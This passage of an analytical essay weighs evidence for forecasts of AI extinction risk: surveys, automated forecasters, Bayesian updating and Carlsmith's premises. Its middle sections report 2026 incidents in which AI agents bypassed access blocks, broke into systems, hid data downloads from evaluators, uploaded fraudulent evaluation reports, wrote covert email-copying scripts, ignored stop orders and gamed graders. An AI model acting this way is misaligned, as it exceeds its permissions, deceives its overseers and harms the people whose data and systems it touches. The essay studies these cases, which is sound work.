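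In a separate study, the institute built conditional trees, which are sets of linked questions that a forecaster can follow over time. Interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to name events that would most change their estimate of the risk, then asked which later events would matter most if those had happened. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their probability of extinction by 2100. On average, the trees' questions resolving in 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

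Eight is a small number, and the measure depends on how people think they would react to hypothetical events. Silver's forecasts of the Republican primaries suggest that people adjust more when a surprise actually happens. Still, the trees commit both sides in writing to what evidence should change their estimates, which a bare 20% or 0.12% does not. In a few years, the institute can check whether they changed their estimates as they said they should.

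### What surveys of researchers measure

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the third survey, of 2,778 people in 2023. The fourth took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake.

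The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

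With so few replies, the survey alone can't show what researchers in general think. Only about 4% of those invited replied and gave at least 10%, so the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 4% to 96%. In 2023 most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely, but worried people within each group may still have replied more often. Portfolio says that the fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

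The wording has a large effect on some answers. Respondents in the fourth survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it is 56 years later. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls between the two dates, so someone who used the survey to support his premise about timelines could put its probability above or below 50% by choosing the wording.

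Answers about extinction in the 2023 survey were inconsistent in a similar way. One group gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. Another group gave a median of 10% to the same outcome resulting from human failure to control AI, although this is a narrower event. The narrower question may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

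The surveys allow one rough check on accuracy. The expected date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, so three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers expected too little progress. But the dates may have moved partly because each survey had different respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered authors from only two conferences.

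Expert panels can also disagree about events much closer than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if business continued as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, even though the threshold for deaths is much lower. The 18 risks overlap, so the panels don't strictly contradict each other, but they seem to expect very different outcomes over the next few years. It will be possible to score these forecasts, unlike forecasts of extinction.

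### From small losses to extinction

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO, which Harford's column called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook) forecasts losses of many sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it on 11 September. Four leading language models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations. The institute publishes the median of the four and repeats the exercise every week (project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

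The table compares AIRO's launch forecasts with those the institute's human experts made earlier in 2026. Both sets of forecasts are for a catastrophe in which AI is the main cause and at least a tenth of humanity dies.

| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford gave AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5%, but even a figure of 6% would conflict with Hubinger's estimate. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two of the models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and language models' errors tend to be correlated, so their median deserves less weight than the median of four independent forecasts.

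The evidence for taking these models' forecasts seriously comes from short questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The forecaster de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest. But about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested earlier models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Every step of a chain after the first is a conditional question, so AI forecasters' good results don't yet show that they could estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's later premises well.

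AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents with misaligned AI. Harford points out that we can observe small losses, and we might learn something about large ones from them. Suppose records showed a 50% chance per decade of an AI accident that kills at least 100 people and a 10% chance of one that kills at least 10,000. That is a fivefold drop in probability for a hundredfold rise in deaths. If the pattern continued up to eight billion deaths, the chance of extinction would be about 0.09% per decade.

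Small errors grow quickly when extrapolated this far. If the figure for 10,000 deaths were 5% instead of 10%, the same calculation would put extinction at about 0.006%, about fifteen times lower. Forecasters would need to see many accidents to tell 5% from 10%, and we should hope there are never that many. AIRO also treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so some of its smaller losses may involve no deaths. A forecaster could therefore predict expensive cyberattacks perfectly without showing any skill at predicting mass killing.

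The calculation also assumes that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. This is fairly plausible for epidemics, where a more contagious virus can turn a local outbreak into a global one, but less plausible for AI takeover. The institute's panel expects major AI accidents to come most often from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, while an AI system trying to take power might cause no visible harm until it was strong enough to succeed. In that case, years of small losses would reveal little about the largest one. Small disasters could also make extinction less likely by alarming governments into acting, as some of the panel's forecasters expected.

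Forecasts from the same panel show that the group more worried about smaller AI disasters can be less worried about extinction. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. In the 2022 tournament, however, the superforecasters had put the risk of extinction at 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. If the smaller disaster happens, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by only 1.13 to 1, and it won't show whether 0.38% was too low.

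## What evidence would each step need, and how much exists?

A forecaster's record on short questions is a poor guide to their estimates of extinction, so each step in an argument needs evidence of its own. Such evidence comes in five main kinds. They are listed here from strongest to weakest, using the example of an asteroid strike that ends civilisation:

1. Frequencies from a fitting reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Craters show how often large asteroids have hit the Earth.
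2. A tested causal theory. Orbital mechanics can show whether a particular asteroid will hit, even if it has never hit anything before.
3. Measurements of a related quantity. A mission that nudges a small asteroid off course suggests how well people could deflect a large one.
4. Analogy. The way governments cooperated in past emergencies suggests how they would cooperate in this one.
5. Bare judgement. Someone guesses whether the survivors could rebuild.

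The order reflects what each kind of evidence can do at its best, but even a lot of data may be nearly useless if it comes from the wrong cases. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending that pattern to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years.

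titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation needs it to hold for another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power of 1.5 × 7).

### How far one observation should move a step

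Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation E should change the probability of a claim. In terms of odds, it is

odds after E = odds before E × [P(E given the claim is true) / P(E given it is false)]

Carlsmith assigns a probability of 40% to the claim about alignment difficulty, which is odds of 2 to 3. An observation that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the odds to 6 to 3 and the probability to 67%.

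Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the claim is true in 400 of 1,000 similar cases, and E appears in 60% of those and 20% of the other 600. E then appears in 240 + 120 = 360 cases, and the claim is true in 240 of them, or 67%. E is absent in the remaining 640, and the claim is true in 160 of those, or 25%. So anyone who would raise their probability from 40% to 67% on finding E must lower it to 25% if they look for E and don't find it.

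An alarming observation may have little effect on the probability of a claim. If the observation appears in 60% of cases where the claim is true and 50% of cases where the claim is false, it raises a 40% probability only to 44%.

The steps below follow Carlsmith's premises except at the fourth step. His fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, while the fourth step here requires only that AI systems misbehave in use. The fifth step covers serious damage.

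### Building capable agents

The first step needs AI agents that can plan and act well enough to compete with people for power. The best-known evidence, METR's time horizon for software tasks, measures a related ability. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time each task takes a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

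The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limits. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or longer.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 40 minutes of o1, released in December 2024, fell within that range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was outside it, so correcting for this makes recent progress look more impressive compared with earlier progress.

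A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work closely enough. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that mistakes seldom have consequences. He concludes that the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI could threaten humanity. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially, but that models still did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

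Records of real work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

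By October, OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a modest success rate had roughly doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. The success rate matters for a takeover because a long plan needs reliable parts. An agent that succeeds at each part 46% of the time would complete ten in a row about once in 2,400 attempts, unless it could notice and repair its own failures.

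Progress may also be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but calls that share very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

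Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence made public.

These measurements are strong evidence that AI agents are becoming more capable, but weaker evidence that agents will soon manage months of open-ended work, since that requires the trend to continue and extend to tasks that nobody can score automatically.

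### Incentives to deploy them

Companies' behaviour is direct evidence for the second step. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September. To keep coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. List prices overstate what this use costs OpenAI, and the company has a commercial interest in the product, but researchers would be unlikely to offer so much for something useless.

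The debate about slowing down AI development also suggests that companies have strong incentives to continue. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If these companies expected to gain by slowing down alone, they wouldn't need their rivals to agree.

But most of this evidence concerns agents that people supervise. METR found that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI's help, but that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. An argument for takeover assumes that there are incentives to give agents wide powers over long periods, yet some institutions are moving to tighten control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, several US banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access, and India's central bank has proposed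 that banks be able to override or switch off any model.

### The difficulty of alignment

The best support for Carlsmith's third premise is a partly tested causal theory about training. Developers reward behaviour that scores well, so training reinforces any cheating that the grader overlooks.

Some of the 2026 incidents fit this theory. In one, an OpenAI model bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that another AI model graded the work, marked some of the answers correct and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that similar rewards may have contributed to July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers could test his hypothesis by training two copies of a model, one with a grader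 that catches cheating and one with a grader that misses it, then comparing how often each copy breaks rules on new tasks.

Fixing the graders may not be easy, because AI systems do some of the grading. On 6 October, a model responsible for automatic checks tried to upload fraudulent reports of an evaluation's results. Attempts to make a model safer may also have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

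These incidents show that current methods are unreliable, but the premise concerns how hard it would be to find reliable ones. New technologies often have faults that engineers later fix. Suppose reports like these are 95% likely if alignment is much harder and 70% likely if it is an ordinary engineering problem. Then they should raise Carlsmith's 40% only to about 48%.

Expert opinion adds some support. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's latest model is very good at pleasing an AI grader and often does something other than what its user wanted. Both are judgements, though Hubinger's draws on knowledge of what his colleagues have tried.

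### Misbehaviour in use

The fourth step is the only one with frequencies from closely related cases. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that this isn't a failure rate for ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. The rate also depends on the model. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

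Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found a higher rate. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of a violation, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Surveys of companies measure how many have seen at least one violation, rather than how often agents commit them. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that nearly two-thirds of enterprises had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope. The rate per task could still be much lower than one run in five. If each company had given agents 1,000 tasks and about one task in 950 led to a violation, 65% of companies would see at least one.

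Together, this evidence is enough to settle the modest claim that AI agents sometimes break limits set by their operators. There is much less evidence that they do so to gain lasting power, and none of these incidents caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. Using them to raise the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise to 100% would require changing what the premise means.

### Two readings of the same incidents

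The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards the incidents of 2026 as early losses of control. He told an audience in November that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken over much of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

Others see failures of testing and security that companies can fix. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, says an agent works to finish its task and doesn't reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted. If he is right, narrower permissions and better monitoring should prevent most incidents.

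Under both readings, agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task, so most incidents don't help us decide which is right. Rule-breaking that doesn't help with the task is more informative. Financiarul describes an OpenAI agent that kept developing a way around its ban on web access after it had found another route to the answer, and even after the task had ended. Another agent entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded more than 147,000 rows of non-public data and didn't tell its evaluators what it had done. A simple drive to finish the task doesn't explain the first case well, although training that rewarded similar workarounds might have made them a habit.

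Other details favour the milder reading. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic research model broke into unrelated accounts but backed off. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information only after its attempts to abort had failed. A system trying to gain power would have had little reason to back off or try to abort.

The fourth step concerns behaviour, and an agent that persistently works around restrictions can cause damage whether or not it wants anything. The step therefore does not require AI systems to have aims, which some people doubt is possible. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, for example, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that in early 2025 his main argument against the risk began with the point that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill us.

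Incident counts don't yet settle the matter either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If use of agents grew faster than that, the rate per task fell. Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's public page lists 19, while ITPro mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches.

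In October, three US agencies defined a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without instructions from an operator or an attacker. This definition could make future incident counts easier to compare. If companies reported these incidents and how many tasks their agents attempted, researchers could see whether fixes were working.

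### Escalation beyond correction

The fifth step requires AI systems that people can't stop in time. The nearest evidence is how quickly people have noticed and stopped today's agents. Agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. OpenAI most recently disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it didn't discover until August or September. If AI progress really has doubled in speed, as much progress now happens during a three-month delay as used to happen in six months.

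Operators have still regained control each time. In a small example from February, an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she ran to her computer and stopped it there. In the British tests, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused.

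At 11.3 incidents a day, there were about 340 in 30 days, and none led to a lasting loss of human control. If the incidents were independent, the chance of one escalating that far would be below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies to the systems of mid-2026. titotal makes the same objection to estimating extinction risk from the deaths AI has caused so far. That estimate would probably be very low, but it would describe current technology instead of the future systems people fear.

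Predictions about more capable systems rest mostly on theory and judgement. Cotra expects that AI systems improved by other AI systems could easily overpower humanity. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each faster generation leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects capabilities to grow gradually and safety measures to keep pace. He compares the AI assistants that would protect people from AI persuasion to spam filters. His argument works best if the defending systems are at least as capable as the attacking ones and don't share their faults. The incidents in which AI graders missed or committed violations give some reason to doubt the second condition.

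### A permanent result

Nobody can measure whether a loss of control would be permanent, because none has occurred on that scale. The closest evidence comes from studying how people argue about it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It finds that LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree about whether people could recover from a serious AI failure.

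LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that existential risks allow no second chance. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that losing control of AI would be an existential catastrophe. LeCun's argument draws on history, but no past technology could plan against the people developing the countermeasures.

Carlsmith's last premise is partly an ethical question, but it also depends on whether humans could regain power from AI systems that understood their plans and controlled the resources they needed. Failed attempts to overthrow dictators offer an analogy, but dictators age and need other people's cooperation, and an AI system might do neither.

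### What should change each estimate

For each step, the table lists the main support and two observations that should change its probability. Each observation should be considerably more likely if one side of the dispute is right than if the other is.

| Step | Main support so far | Should lower the estimate | Should raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents | Measurements of task length and success | Success on real four-to-eight-hour tasks stays near 35% for a year | Agents complete month-long projects that independent experts judge useful |
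| Incentives to deploy | Data on use and spending | Companies keep agents' powers narrow even when more autonomous agents are cheap | Companies widen agents' powers soon after costly incidents |
| Alignment difficulty | A partly tested theory of training | Better graders nearly eliminate violations, including in more capable models | Violations return in new forms after each repair |
| Misbehaviour in use | Frequencies from tests and incident reports | Audits of ordinary products find that violations per task fall tenfold | Audits find that agents in ordinary products often hide serious violations |
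| Escalation beyond correction | Frequencies from weaker systems | Operators regain control in realistic drills as quickly with each new generation of models | An agent keeps operating for weeks despite attempts to remove it |
| Permanent result | Analogy and judgement | Institutions that rely on AI can resume the work themselves within days | Institutions can't do without AI systems even after finding serious faults in them |

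People who record their expectations before evidence arrives can see how much it should surprise them. For example, METR's report on Anthropic found a speed-up of about 2 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so the finding should change their forecasts considerably. Zvi had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his view only slightly. Both reactions can be consistent with Bayes' rule, but someone who expected the speed-up and still treats the report as a shock is counting the same evidence twice.

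### How much evidence is enough?

People who agree about the incidents may still disagree about what follows from them. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down podcast guests' arguments about existential risk and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

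| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The expected share is how often each type would appear if people disagreed about all premises equally often. They disagreed about factual premises only half as often as expected, so more reports of incidents may not bring the two sides much closer. Experiments that test causes, such as the comparison of two graders, should help more. The episodes ended in March 2026, before the summer's incidents, and podcast guests don't represent all experts. Three-quarters of the conclusions in the study relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so a chained estimate may leave out its weakest step.

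titotal thinks the evidence is so poor that numerical estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. titotal suggests eight reasons for such disagreement:

- People invent numbers when they have no data.
- The data that do exist come from much smaller events.
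- A probability has no natural lower limit above zero, unlike the population of a country, so a guess can be wrong by a huge factor.
- The first numbers people see influence their answers.
- People treat middling probabilities as a sign of humility.
- Errors compound over several steps.
- Other biases affect judgement, such as vivid memories of films about killer AI or a wish to believe that one's own work matters.
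- People copy respected members of their group.

The fourth reason has experimental support. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% to extinction from AI by 2100. A follow-up survey gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal concludes that at least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Experts who have studied each step may be less easily influenced by how a question is asked than these members of the public, but an author could check by estimating every step in both formats.

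titotal's point about humility concerns the standard of proof. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might say 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate that titotal cites is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Ignorance about an event is therefore no reason to give it at least 5%. It is no reason to give it a tiny probability either, and geologists reached the low figure for Yellowstone by studying past eruptions, which have no equivalent for AI takeover.

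The starting figure can matter more than the evidence. Suppose one person starts at 5% and demands proof before going lower, while another starts at 0.1% and demands proof before going higher. An observation would have to be about 53 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to bring the second person up to 5%. The same observation would take the first person to 73%. None of the 2026 incidents provides evidence nearly that strong about the last two steps, so both people can study every report carefully and still disagree almost as much as before.

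## Is a probability with little data behind it worth stating?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished October 2026) that numerical estimates of this risk are too unreliable for governments to use. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for evidence. But most of the probabilities people come across come from an established method, so people tend to assume that any number has a method behind it. A guess stated as a percentage can then get more trust than it deserves.

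### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Tetlock has argued that Greece's possible exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, still resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction caused by AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have been. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed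 many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can take the place of past cases as the basis for a probability. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Real examples are rare, but asteroid risk is nearly one. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and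 it doesn't address loss of control.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. In explaining their estimates, participants wrote, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might leave Earth alone and look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

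A forecaster could still ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a contest would need about a trillion questions to give the first forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With a measure that punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would need about a hundred million.

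Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, by a rough calculation. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of overstating small risks, but nobody has run such a test on the people who publish p(doom) figures. The test would cover ordinary rare events, such as bank failures or sudden resignations, and its result might not apply to extinction.

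### What Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim

In the preface to the reissued essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They want the people who receive these numbers, especially policymakers, to know that no validated model or method produced them, but they aren't asking people who work on AI safety to stop using probabilities. In the original essay, they also accept such forecasts as an academic activity and as possibly helpful to private companies. They agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to the weak support for these particular numbers and concede that better support could in theory appear.

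The objection to stating such a probability treats extinction from AI as a single event. A chained estimate divides it into steps, and the early steps have much better evidence than the last ones, so the objection is strongest against the last steps. The final probability is still open to the objection, because a product can't be more reliable than its least reliable factor.

The objection also applies to low numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under their essay pointed out that this is itself a probability judgement about an event with no precedent. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies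 a threshold of roughly 0.015%. The investor Marc Andreessen gives 0%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls that a logical impossibility, since nobody can rule out something whose conditions nobody has tested. A probability of zero breaks no rule of logic, but under Bayes' rule no future evidence could raise it.

One of their reasons for expecting inflated estimates is mistaken. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure of the true chance gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the possibilities, although the median may be closer to what we mean by her belief. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. The mean is 1.7% and the median is 0.1%. Her probability of the event is 1.7%, by the law of total probability, so reporting the mean doesn't exaggerate it.

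### Numbers for events without precedent

Molly Hickman replied to the essay in 2024, when she worked for the forecasting website Metaculus. She had worked with Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the study that brought together 22 people with opposing views. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they write about policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". She adds that words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, so someone who says 0.01% is easier to understand and criticise.

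She also thinks forecasts are useful because they change. In December 2021, after a hundred people had answered, Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. News outlets contradicted one another during those weeks, and at least two ran headlines saying an invasion was unlikely or wouldn't happen. But new evidence arrived almost daily, and the question had an answer within months. Forecasts of extinction have neither advantage. They may also change because different people answered or the wording changed, in which case the change doesn't reflect new evidence about AI.

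In another of Hickman's examples, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person raises her estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. The first person's change breaks the rules of probability, because an event she gave a 1% chance can multiply her estimate by at most 100, to one in 10,000. The error accidentally supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the two had said "tiny" and "quite likely".

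Her strongest point is about using forecasts to find the events that would come before a catastrophe. She cites James Acton, who has written about the risk of nuclear escalation. He compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American election from the few held before 1804. But he still thinks it is worth asking, for example, how much the risk would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. To answer, people have to explain how one event would lead to another, and their explanation can be useful even if the final percentage is poor.

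### Alexander's defence

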